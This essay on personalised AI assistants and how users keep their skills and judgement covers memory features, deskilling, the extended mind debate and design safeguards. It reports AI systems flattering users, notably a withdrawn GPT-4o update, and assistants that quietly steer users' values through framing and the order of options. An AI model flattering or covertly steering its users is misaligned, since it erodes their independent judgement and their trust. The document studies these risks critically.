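# Personalised AI that leaves its users able to manage without it: design proposals and evidence

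## What it means to stay independent of a personalised AI system

A personalised AI system adapts to one user by storing memories about them, inferring a profile of them or learning their preferences. The best-known examples in 2026 are general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which now carry information from one conversation to the next. Their users get answers that fit their own circumstances, but they may also lose skills they no longer practise, fail to learn skills because the system does the work for them, or make choices that the system has shaped without their noticing. To stay independent while using such a system, a person must be able to stop using it and still do the work acceptably, and to tell their own judgement from the system's suggestions.

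Suppose a charity worker writes reports to the foundations that fund the charity, explaining what each grant paid for. Their AI assistant drafts these reports in the worker's style, using several years of past reports as examples. It can find the grant officers' names and the tone each prefers in the worker's email. It has also inferred the worker's priorities, mostly from what they cut and what they move to the top. The worker now only corrects the drafts, which takes an hour, whereas writing took two days. The funders are happy with the results.

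### How an assistant becomes personal

The simplest ingredient is stored memory. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024 as a list of notes that it saved during conversations, usually on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and builds a picture of the user without being asked. A much more capable version followed in June 2026. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about flash equipment for underwater photography. The model without memory gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible, while the model with memory starts from the camera, housing and lights the user owns and names the part to buy.

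Personalised AI can draw on more than a user's chats. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a feature that draws on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search.

*MAPLE* (2026) proposes an architecture for personalised assistants. The system searches its memory for preferences relevant to the question, loads them as text into the model's context window (the material the model processes before it answers), and adds an instruction to adapt the reply. The model itself need not change. Two people can ask the same model the same question and get different answers because the text around the question differs. In principle, this helps users stay independent, because a person can read text, correct it and take a copy elsewhere.

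Users write little of their own profile. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users who had donated their chat histories. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request. About half of all the entries held psychological information, such as a note that the user fears failure, particularly in major career decisions. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that over 95% of entries were unrequested. They also found passing symptoms recorded as lasting diagnostic traits. Both teams detected requests by looking for words like "remember", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently, though probably too few to change the result. Unrequested entries can still be accurate, and Dash and colleagues judged that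 84% of the entries they studied rested directly on what the user had said.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training on feedback works: the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals in an update to its GPT-4o model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and that memory made the effect worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Such training fits one shared model to its users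 in general rather than to any one of them, but it influences how the model uses the personal details that memory supplies.

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, put both matters into a small formal model. Let S be the user's actual state (their goals, deadlines, how overloaded they are), H everything the system has observed, and A what the system does. Since the system's information about this particular user can come only from H, it follows that

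I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An assistant can fit its user no more closely than its observations allow. A better model can make fuller use of H, but past that point a closer fit takes more data. (The inequality is only a ceiling, and an action can reflect someone's state closely without doing them any good.) The model also separates R, the user's rating on the spot, from U, their considered view of whether the help benefited them. The system receives R. It mostly does not receive U, because the consequences may show only later, so a system that optimises R as a stand-in can push R up while U stays where it was. The charity worker's approval of a finished draft is an R. Whether they can still write a report in two years' time belongs to U, and nobody asks them about it on the day.

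### Competence and authenticity

Philosophers call what is at risk here autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* defines it most simply as governing oneself, by considerations and desires that do not simply come from outside. Accounts of autonomy usually require competence and authenticity, and *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies both conditions to people who make decisions with AI support. Competence means having the abilities that practical reasoning needs, such as memory, planning and self-control, and, within a given field, the skill to make informed judgements. Authenticity means acting on motives and values that are one's own. A person can lose either in one field and keep it in the rest of their life. Some losses may be worth accepting. Buijsman and colleagues allow that a programmer who gets worse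 at coding alone may have no complaint if programmer and assistant together do better than the programmer used to.

An assistant can weaken its user's competence immediately, because it rarely signals its own failures. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan, but users of most AI systems have no comparable indicator and cannot easily tell which outputs to check. The charity worker, for example, gets last year's attendance figure in a paragraph that sounds exactly like their own writing. The familiar voice may well make the error harder to spot, though this is conjecture. Competence can also decline over months and years through lack of practice.

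Authenticity is harder to check. Suppose the drafts open with the charity's youth project because the first few reports did. The charity worker leaves the order alone, the system records this as a preference, and after a year every funder thinks the charity is mainly about young people. Perhaps the charity worker now thinks so too, and it is unclear whether they changed their mind or the assistant changed it for them. Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimum condition that a person must be able to become aware of a shift in their values, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits with who they are. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with a writing assistant slanted for or against social media. Most participants did not notice the slant, yet they were more likely than a control group to echo it when asked for their opinion afterwards.

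*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a system can influence users without their noticing and without saying anything false, through framing, the order of options and a warm tone. It also describes substitution, in which the system takes over functions that belonged to the user through a series of small handovers. In both cases, the user appears to have consented.

Competence and authenticity are not fully separable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relates them slightly differently, treating competence (understanding, planning, self-regulation) as the basis for both endorsing one's reasons and carrying out one's choices. That seems right for the charity worker. Someone who no longer understands how a funder reads a report is poorly placed to endorse the order the assistant puts it in.

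### Offloading, dependence and lost skill

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid. *Get the unbalance right* (Florean, Stragà and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of setting a reminder and writing a note. The charity worker offloads when they let the assistant keep track of deadlines. Offloading can be harmless. *Brainrot* (2026) gives the example of the calculator, which makes adults who already know arithmetic more productive with little or no harm to their abilities. Buijsman and colleagues think calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but agree that this is rarely a problem.

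Personalisation makes it easier to hand tasks to an AI system. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reviews research finding that people offload more when doing so takes less effort. That research concerns memory and fairly simple devices, but the reasoning plausibly applies to personalised AI too. An assistant that already has the background spares its user the effort of explaining it, and that effort was one reason to do the task oneself.

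A person depends on a system when they cannot, or will not, do a task acceptably without it. This can happen without any loss of skill. The charity worker may write as well as ever and still be stuck when the assistant goes down, because the grant officers' preferences and the record of what the charity promised them exist nowhere else in usable form.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. If the charity worker wrote reports unaided for ten years and now cannot turn a spreadsheet of results into a convincing first page, they have been deskilled. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the system did the work that would have taught it. This has happened to a colleague who joined last year, has only ever corrected drafts, and has never been able to write that page.

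The distinction between deskilling and never-skilling comes from medicine, where *AI In Dental Education* applies never-skilling to people in training and deskilling to experienced clinicians. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, considers this division too simple, because a senior doctor facing an unfamiliar illness is a novice for that illness and can fail to learn it for the same reason a student would. Greengrass also points out that a single unaided test may not tell the two conditions apart, since both people fail it, but that someone who once had the skill should relearn it faster. This prediction comes from memory research, and Greengrass has yet to test it on clinicians. If it holds, a refresher may be enough for the charity worker, while the colleague needs teaching from the beginning.

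### Why good assisted work reveals so little

If the charity worker and the new colleague each receive the same draft, approve it and send it off, the funder gets two identical reports. Only one of the two people could have written the report alone, and the funder cannot tell which by reading the reports. Good results with the assistant on are evidence about the person and the system together. By themselves, they are not evidence of unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the system switched off.

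Results achieved with AI help can mislead. Greengrass draws on research which finds that the conditions that make learning effortful can also make it last, so help that makes a task easier may improve today's result but reduce what the person learns. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports on an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people did better while they had generative AI, but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access to it. Asking users about their progress is a weak substitute for testing them. The same paper describes experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logic problems, but they overestimated how well they had done.

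A developer who looks only at usage figures will have trouble noticing any of this. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, observes that behaviours that reduce autonomy, such as anticipating what people want and sparing them effort, tend to count as successes on measures of engagement and efficiency, and the charity worker's assistant would score well on both.

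### Four kinds of design

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) recommends that designers treat preserving users' autonomy and competence as a "first-class design constraint". Proposals for preserving them fall roughly into four groups.

A decoupling safeguard is a feature that keeps a person's work, data and judgement separable from the system, so that the person can stop using it. For the charity worker, this might mean a contact list in an ordinary address book, past reports in files the charity owns, and a page of priorities the worker wrote. Talebirad and colleagues built their prototype assistant on user-owned files for a related reason, to keep memory under the user's control. ChatGPT largely lets users delete their profile, but this is different from, and weaker than, letting them leave with a usable copy.

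Independent-performance checks are regular tests of how well someone works without the assistant. Twice a year, for example, the charity worker might write one section of a report with the assistant off, and a colleague would compare it with earlier attempts. This would detect deskilling, but it could completely miss the problem of the contacts if the colleague supplies all the facts beforehand.

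Graceful degradation is a planned, stepwise loss of function that lets the user carry on when the service fails or the vendor withdraws it. For example, the system might stop drafting text, but the user could still open the outline, the figures and the list of deadlines. *Responsible Personalisation* calls for a similar process, named graceful decommissioning, at the end of a robot's life, which includes rebuilding the user's independence.

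Influence disclosure means telling users that a system is steering their choices, how it does so, and for what purpose. A note above the draft could explain that the youth project comes first because it came first in the last six reports. ChatGPT already does part of this by listing the chats, files and emails that contributed to a personalised answer, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The list also doesn't state the purpose of the influence. *Situating Vulnerability* questions whether disclosure alone can protect autonomy, because a user may agree to something on the surface without having made the decision their own.

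These four labels group ideas from education, automation research and human-computer interaction, and no field has adopted them as a standard. Writers use other names for similar ideas, sometimes with slightly different meanings. For example, Greengrass proposes "AI-off" anchors for doctors, while Buijsman and colleagues propose training regimens like those of pilots. Both have people work with the system off, but the anchors are meant to measure skills and the regimens to maintain them.

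## Philosophical arguments: when relying on a tool costs a person autonomy

Some philosophers hold that a tool can become part of its user's mind if the user relies on it closely enough. Testing a person with the assistant off assumes that the whole person remains without it, which these philosophers dispute. On this view, the charity worker without the assistant is missing part of their mind.

### Otto's notebook

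*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. Their extended mind thesis is that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind if they play the right role in that person's thinking.

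The argument rests on the principle that a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it. One of Clark and Chalmers' examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit gaps. Turning a shape by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and Clark and Chalmers regard that as part of working out the answer.

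Clark and Chalmers don't extend the mind to every tool. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. Without limits like these, the thesis leads to what *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* calls "cognitive bloat", where the mind spreads to things nobody would call mental. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail the conditions for most people, although certain files on someone's own computer might meet them.

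If a tool does count as part of its user's mind, taking it away looks like an injury. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with their person. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, 2024) discusses work by Carter and Palermos, who compare deliberately destroying a smartphone that has become part of its owner's mind to an assault on the brain.

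The thesis also casts doubt on unaided tests, since testing Otto without his notebook would be like testing Inga without part of her memory. Clark and Chalmers consider the reply that only the abilities a person can take anywhere count as real thinking. They agree that these portable abilities are worth studying, but not that they make up the whole mind. Sleep and drink interrupt Inga's memory too, and we still count her beliefs as hers.

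It seems right that Otto's failure without the notebook doesn't show that he is bad at finding museums in his ordinary life. But his bad score still shows what would happen if he lost the notebook, and he has good reason to want to know that. A patient facing an operation that might damage their memory would want similar information about their brain.

### AI extenders

In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) consider tools that, unlike a notebook, carry out mental work themselves and learn about their users. They define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person to enable or improve their thinking, and whose removal takes away at least all of its benefit. They write A[E] for a person A extended by a tool E, and A[∅] for the same person after the tool is removed. The loss exceeds the benefit in cases of atrophy, where A[∅] does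 worse than A did before having E.

Translation shows how extension differs from other ways of using AI. Someone who has a machine translate a whole novel has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the result and learns to translate better has internalised part of what the machine does, and needs it less. Extension lies between these. The person leaves the easy sentences to the machine, translates the hard ones and corrects the machine's mistakes, and the two together do better than either alone. The charity worker probably began close to extension and has drifted towards outsourcing, since an hour of corrections leaves most of the thinking to the assistant.

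Hernández-Orallo and Vold sort the risks into five groups. The first is atrophy and safety. People tend to avoid mental effort, and those who have let a skill go are vulnerable when the tool fails. The second is moral status and identity, which includes whether a company may remove an extender because its user can no longer afford it. The third is responsibility and trust, where they warn that manufacturers may prefer a "human in the loop" because the human then takes the blame. The fourth is interference and control, which covers manipulation. An extender that models its user closely to improve some measure of their performance can become a sophisticated means of surveillance and steering. The fifth is education and assessment, which includes whether students should sit exams with the extender (A[E]) or without it (A[∅]). Hernández-Orallo and Vold think that taking it away for an exam might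 even be unethical.

They nevertheless recommend that developers build extenders that can be removed without disabling the user, and that certifiers examine what happens when an extender changes or stops. This is consistent with their argument, because if removing a tool can injure someone, developers have a reason to design it so that removal is safe.

### Clark's hygiene and AI as part of the self

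In a 2025 article on generative AI, Clark called for "extended cognitive hygiene", which roughly means learning which outside resources to trust, and when. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, describes what can happen without it. While working on a thesis, Adhikari spent hours asking AI systems for explanations and comparisons and felt well informed, but then wrote little and remembered less than expected. Adhikari argues that offloading does harm when it replaces a person's own attempt to explain something, but not when it supports that attempt. This is one person's experience plus a theory, but it makes Clark's proposal somewhat more concrete.

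Hygiene is hard to reconcile with the extended mind, because Otto accepts his notes automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that generative AI fails this condition of automatic acceptance and that its users should adjust their trust to the case. It therefore separates "constitutive" extension, as with the notebook, from "adaptive" extension, as with AI. One could reply that people also check their own memories. If Inga feels unsure of the address and looks at a map, the memory is still hers. But spending an hour looking for errors in a draft is much more like reading a colleague's work than like remembering.

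The condition also has the strange consequence that an assistant counts more readily as part of a charity worker's mind if the worker signs every draft unread than if they check the figures. So a tool can meet the extended mind thesis's standard for being part of someone's mind without that person being autonomous in how they use it.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further than Clark and argue that designers should model AI as part of the self. Safety would then come from "cognitive co-regulation", in which person and system constrain each other, rather than from outside control of the system alone. They see the danger as unstructured delegation, which leads to deskilling, and they want systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. They answer the objection that AI systems have no real intentions by saying that their claim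 concerns how the system functions in someone's thinking, regardless of what it is like inside. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework and that its main concepts are still hard to measure.

The recommendations are sensible, but they don't depend on the thesis. Someone who regards the assistant as a separate and fallible adviser would make the same ones, arguably with more conviction, because showing sources and prompting users to verify claims both treat the system as separate from the user and open to doubt.

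### Does it matter that a company owns the tool?

Critics of the comparison with Otto can point out that he owns his notebook and its entries stay as he wrote them, whereas the charity worker's assistant belongs to a company, may change overnight, and adapts to the worker without being asked. *The ethics of extension*, from the think tank Autonomy, raises the possibility that part of one's mind could be full of adverts.

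Ownership is the weakest of these points. Clark and Chalmers don't include it in their conditions, and a rented notebook would serve Otto equally well. They even allow that a spouse or a secretary, who would have their own interests, could hold some of a person's beliefs. But ownership does affect power. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company, Mass Analytica, that stores people's extended memories, strips out the names, and uses the data to train a system for swaying voters, including some who supplied the data. This looks worse if the memories are treated as part of the users' minds.

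Changes made without notice are harder to judge. In later work, Vold and Hernández-Orallo argued that a manufacturer should get informed consent before any update because, on a strict reading of the thesis, modifying an extender is comparable to modifying the brain. Clowes and colleagues offer the counterexample of someone who relies on a display for facts about women's basketball. If the manufacturer quietly fixes a bug that made some of those facts wrong, it alters the user's beliefs without asking, yet the user would hardly object. But an update that keeps every function can still do harm if it moves the controls and leaves a skilled user clumsy for weeks. Requiring consent for every update therefore seems too strict. It matters more whether the change serves the purpose for which the person relies on the tool, and whether they can notice and undo it when it doesn't.

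The notebook comparison fails most clearly over adaptation. Otto wrote every entry himself, whereas Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saves nearly all of its memories without being asked. A defender of the thesis could drop the condition of past endorsement, as *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* proposes. But then a line such as "prefers to open with the youth project" might count as the charity worker's own preference before they had ever considered it, which is the wrong result for anyone who cares about authenticity.

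Clowes and colleagues give a related hypothetical case in which someone decides to diet, but an assistant trained on their past behaviour keeps showing them takeaway offers. They add that a fitness tracker uses personal data to help people become someone different. The two tools differ largely in who sets the goal.

These objections defeat the claim that a personalised assistant is just a better notebook, but they don't show that taking one away is harmless. Many philosophers prefer the "embedded" view, on which tools support thinking without becoming part of it. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even on this view, anyone who disrupts an environment in which a person is reasoning owes a justification proportionate to what they cut off. The paper bases this on cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own thinking. If that is correct, users have a claim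 against abrupt withdrawal whether or not the assistant is part of their mind.

### A missing resource or a changed person

If the charity worker does badly on the first day without the assistant, they may have lost the ability to write reports, or they may only be missing the grant officers' names. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) insists on separating these explanations, because a drop in performance after the tool is removed is not by itself evidence that using it damaged the person.

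They distinguish two quantities. The first is the gap between someone's work with AI and their work without it:

D = Y(with AI) − O(without AI).

The second compares unaided work after two different histories:

R = average of [O(after history Γ) − O(after history Γᶜ)],

where Γ is the history of AI use in question and Γᶜ is some relevant alternative, such as working unaided or using the AI differently. Only R shows what the history of use did to people.

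D and R can differ widely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that workers like this one score 90 with the assistant and 60 without it, so D is 30. If similar workers who never had the assistant also score 60, R is 0 and the whole gap comes from the missing resource. If they score 75, R is −15, and using the assistant has left its users less able to work without it. If they score 50, R is +10, and the users have learned something from the assistant even though D is still 30.

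Testing a worker before and after they adopt an AI can't isolate its effect, since people also improve, forget and get tired without one. Nobody can observe the same worker both with and without the AI over the same period, so in practice researchers must compare groups. A cruder method for a single worker is to run the unaided test twice, once with all the names and figures supplied and once without. If the worker meets their old standard only when these are supplied, the main problem was access to information.

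People who accept the extended mind thesis can still make this distinction, although the thesis seems to threaten it, because if the assistant is part of the person, losing it changes the person. They can restate it as the difference between losing a part and the decline of the parts that remain. If Otto loses his notebook, an exact copy repairs the loss at once, but a decline in the parts that remain takes practice to reverse, if it can be reversed at all.

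### Which skills are worth keeping

Not every loss of skill is worth preventing. Buijsman and colleagues consider it much worse to lose control over one's decisions and values than to lose mental arithmetic or coding ability. They argue that judgement is different partly because it involves metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. People need metacognition to tell whether their decisions are advancing what they care about, and therefore whether to keep relying on the system. Someone who has lost the ability to judge advice is badly placed to notice that they should stop taking it, whereas someone who can no longer do long division can still decide for good reasons to stop using a calculator.

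Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, draw a similar division by asking what a person has reason to value for its own sake. They imagine Theodore, who wants enough money for retirement but has no wish to learn about investing. They think he can reasonably leave most investment decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and accept that his own skill stays undeveloped. But if he always defers to an AI on serious moral choices and can only repeat its reasons, they think he has failed to develop an important part of himself. They consider the reply that the adviser is part of Theodore's mind, so that he reasons morally whenever it does, but note that this depends on a disputed thesis. They prefer an adviser that questions him and makes him work out his own view.

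The two groups of skills overlap more than the examples suggest. Writing code includes deciding what a program should do when something goes wrong, and ordering the projects in a funding report partly means deciding what the charity is for. Routine skills also support judgement. A person with some feel for numbers notices when a typing mistake makes a calculator show ten times the right answer. Calculators are dependable, but AI systems fail without warning, so losing the routine skills in a job done with AI may be unsafe even if losing arithmetic is safe. A profession may also need some of its members to keep a skill that any one of them could freely give up, in case the systems all fail at the same time.

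Philosophical argument can expose bad inferences, such as inferring damage directly from the gap D, and give reasons for protecting judgement first, but it cannot establish the value of R for any real group of people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that early findings on generative AI conflict with the record of older technologies, and that research on static tools may not apply to a tool that helps compose the user's thoughts. To find out whether programmers who stop writing code can still recognise bad code, researchers would have to test them with the assistant off and compare them with programmers who never used one.

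## Design proposals: what would be built

Most designs meant to keep users independent have not been built. A few exist as prototypes, but almost nobody has followed their users for long enough to see whether they keep their skills. Commercial products do little to prevent dependence. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* rated nine deployed agents, including ChatGPT and Claude, from −2 (principle violated) to +2 (principle followed). The principle of preventing unhealthy dependency averaged −1.22, the lowest score among the principles about long-term use. This score is a rough guide, because only three people did the rating and the principle covers flattery and overclaiming as well as lost skill.

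### Warnings and a different division of work

To help users tell good outputs from bad ones, Buijsman and colleagues want systems to supply "defeaters", pieces of information that give the user a reason to doubt an output when it appears. One kind concerns reliability and warns the user when an input is unlike the system's training data, because AI systems fail more often on unfamiliar cases. Another kind supports a different conclusion. For example, NarxCare, which predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted, counts painkillers the patient bought for a pet. A second component could flag prescriptions from vets, so that the doctor would see an innocent reason for a high score.

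Buijsman and colleagues prefer such warnings to explanations of how the AI reached its answer, because tests of popular explanation techniques found that they didn't make users better at rejecting wrong outputs. They acknowledge that the warnings also lack evidence. Comparison with training data probably suits a medical classifier better than a general chatbot, because it is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar to a chatbot. The charity worker would gain more from a cruder check that marks every figure in the draft that doesn't match this year's spreadsheet, including last year's attendance figure. But if the check interrupts people too often, they learn to click past it.

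Buijsman and colleagues also propose changing how people and machines divide the work. In many systems the person's job is to correct the machine's answer, which gives them little practice at the task itself. People also do this job badly, because their attention drifts when errors are rare. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which consultants' problem-solving was 23% worse when a language model wrote the first draft than when they wrote it themselves. They would rather give the person a whole task. A car can adjust the pressure in the pedal and nudge the wheel while the driver keeps driving, and drivers using such a system did not react more slowly. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists. We can only infer that the radiologist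 also keeps their skill, from the fact that they still read every scan alone.

Under this proposal, the charity worker would write the report and the assistant would check it for wrong figures and forgotten promises. This would take more of the worker's time than any other proposal here, because the worker would again do most of the two days of writing.

Whether a division of roles works also depends on what happens to people who disagree with the system. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises can be labelled overprescribers and risk their licences, so they have little real freedom to overrule it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), which includes a checklist for organisations, recommends that systems not penalise users for rejecting suggestions and that interfaces discourage users from approving suggestions by default.

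### Practice and friction

Some work can't be divided so neatly. A coding assistant, for example, is most useful when it works on the same code as the programmer. For such work, Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the whole task alone, which they think is most needed in high-risk work and for people still learning. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) similarly proposes alternating assisted and unassisted problems, with the unassisted ones getting harder and coming with feedback. When Buijsman and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether this kind of training offsets the effects of AI in particular. Each practice task also takes the user as long as it did before the assistant arrived.

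Their fourth proposal, positive friction, concerns authenticity. The system slows the user down before a choice so that they notice what they value. For example, the assistant could ask the charity worker which project matters most this year, and why, before showing them a draft that lists the projects in any order. Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user's values, so that the user needn't examine every small shift. These two ideas conflict if the assistant applies a stored preference, such as "youth project first", before asking the charity worker the question, because the question then comes too late to make them consider what they value.

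Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose much stronger friction. Several AI agents, including a devil's advocate, produce conflicting arguments, and the user has to decide between them. The agents must differ in design, because near-copies of one model would not really disagree. Xu and colleagues expect the conflict to stop people accepting a fluent answer too quickly, but the proposal is theoretical. They also recognise that it would be hard to evaluate, because a user whose eyes keep moving between two arguments may be either thinking hard or confused. They therefore suggest measuring pupil size and brain activity as well. The effort might be worthwhile when a charity decides what to emphasise for the next three years, but few people would accept it when writing a paragraph about room hire.

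### Taking decisions back

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a "recovery mechanism" for people who have already handed over a good deal to AI. In everyday use, the person makes a prediction before seeing the system's. A doctor, for example, commits to a preliminary diagnosis, and the system then shows its own, along with where the two agree and differ. When the user decides to take over, the system stops producing output, leaves a quiet period for them to gather their own thoughts, and then returns decisions to them in stages. Throughout, it logs how well the user does unaided, so that they and their employer can see a decline coming.

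The quiet period can help people recover their attention, but not a lost skill. Margondai and colleagues distinguish "state bandwidth", the attention someone currently has free for their own thinking, from "structural capacity", the underlying skill. State bandwidth can recover within hours, while structural capacity grows or fades over weeks to years. Ten quiet minutes may help the charity worker think about a draft they have been skimming, but won't restore their ability to turn a spreadsheet into a convincing first page. Margondai and colleagues make the same point, and warn that a design that restores only attention could make people feel in control when they are not.

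Margondai and colleagues' model also predicts that as people delegate more, their unaided performance will hold up fairly well until a "surrender threshold" and then drop sharply. Ordinary accounts of skill decay predict a gradual decline. To test this, researchers would follow matched groups with and without AI and test everyone unaided at intervals. They would have to analyse each person separately, because sharp drops at different times average out to a smooth line. Steady decline in individuals would refute the threshold. If the prediction is right, a few good early results are less reassuring for the charity worker than they seem.

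Responsibility returns to the user only if they can do the task again. Otherwise, they continue to share it with the developer and the organisation that deployed the system. This rule is meant to stop a company from handing a failing task to someone who can no longer do it and then blaming them for the result.

The final stage of the model is "preference inversion", in which people no longer want the lost ability back. Margondai and colleagues define it by three conditions, all of which must hold:

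- the person prefers to go on delegating;
- they can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard;
- they discount or deny the loss.

Someone who prefers help but could manage without it is just being efficient. So is someone who can't manage without it, knows this, and thinks the trade was worth making. The charity worker would meet all three conditions if they liked having the drafts, could no longer write a passable report alone, and insisted that they could at any time.

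The third condition needs careful handling because it lets an outsider dismiss what a person says they want. A fair way to apply it would be to ask the charity worker to predict how well they would do alone, test them, and then ask again whether they mind. Preference inversion is also a problem for the recovery mechanism, which starts when the user asks for it, since people who don't want their ability back won't ask. Margondai and colleagues accept that the problem then becomes cultural and political, but a scheduled test would still reach some of these people.

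The cited evidence comes from experiments in which making people think before or while seeing an AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice, though it took more effort and was less popular. These effects occurred within single sessions. According to Margondai and colleagues, no intervention had yet prevented lasting loss of skill.

### Attempting the task first

Predicting first is a small version of a more general decoupling safeguard, in which the user attempts the task before the assistant shows them anything. The attempt protects their competence by giving them practice, and it records what they thought before the system influenced them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) provides some experimental support, finding that people's skill at logic puzzles depended more on how much independent reasoning they kept up than on how often they asked for help. *Designing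 Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a gentler alternative, feedback that helps people regulate how much they hand over.

An assistant could also offer different amounts of help for different purposes. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes delegate, copilot, tutor, coach and examiner modes, and separately measuring performance with and without help. The charity worker might use delegate mode for a routine update and coach mode for a new funder.

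Kadir (2026), in *LearnAdapt Praxis*, describes a working web application that goes further and enforces the separation. It is for adults learning to design AI-supported services at work. The learner first writes a starting response, which the server locks before any coaching begins. They then study the course material, write a specification and record how they tested their design. During these steps they can consult an AI coach, whose instructions limit it to one short question and at most one piece of support. Once the learner begins a final, independent attempt at a new scenario, the server hides their earlier work, blocks requests to the coach and prevents the learner from exporting the project. Access returns when they submit an answer of a minimum length and declare that they worked alone. A human facilitator reviews the project.

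Kadir tested the application with 120 scripted run-throughs containing 3,990 checks, and it passed them all. When the AI provider failed in some of these runs, the application kept the learner's saved work and did not make up a hint. No learners took part, so the tests show that the software enforces its rules but not that anyone learns more by following them. The rules also apply only inside the application, so a learner can still open another chatbot in the next tab. Kadir warns against measuring learning by subtracting the first score from the last, because one scenario may be harder than the other.

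A lock like this seems better suited to the charity worker's new colleague, who is still learning, than to the charity worker on the day a report is due. An experienced person could have a softer rule, such as writing the opening page before the draft appears. They could skip this step by pressing a button, and the system would count how often they did.

### Keeping contexts apart

Another decoupling safeguard is a session without memory, in which the assistant has only what the user types, so their stored profile does not shape its answers. A simpler option is to keep the memory and instruct the model to ignore it. An unusual case study from April 2026 describes what can happen with this approach.

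*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes how one of its two authors built a system for self-regulation on top of a commercial chatbot in February 2026. "System A" had an analytical mode, an emotional mode and a "meta" mode for examining the system itself. One file described the author's values, self-image and attachments, and the model had detailed instructions not to use this material outside emotional mode. On finishing the system, the author told a friend, "It can think for me," and within 48 hours was letting it do so. During a screen-sharing session, an observer noticed that the author had stopped answering and was typing the observer's words into the chatbot instead. The author also asked another acquaintance for criticism that didn't come from an AI, then had System A write the reply and sent it without saying so, though the acquaintance sensed something robotic about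 it.

The author recovered after someone interrupted the session and after medicated sleep, but returned to System A several times before losing interest. They then built "System B", which required the user to delete the conversation and start a new one to change modes, so the personal file was absent whenever the model was supposed to ignore it. Nothing similar happened again.

Cheng and Song explain the difference by the way language models process text. When a model produces a word, it weights every earlier piece of text in its context window. In simplified form, the weight on piece i is

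αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is a score for how relevant that piece is at this point and the sum runs over all the pieces. An exponential is never zero, so neither is αᵢ. An instruction to ignore the personal file can make its weight small, but only removing the file from the window makes it zero. Cheng and Song add that a more detailed instruction may even backfire, because it describes the forbidden material more fully. They offer this as a prediction for others to test.

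The mathematics is right, but it proves only that separation by instruction cannot be guaranteed, not how often it fails. A weight above zero can still be too small to matter, and Cheng and Song agree that models usually follow instructions.

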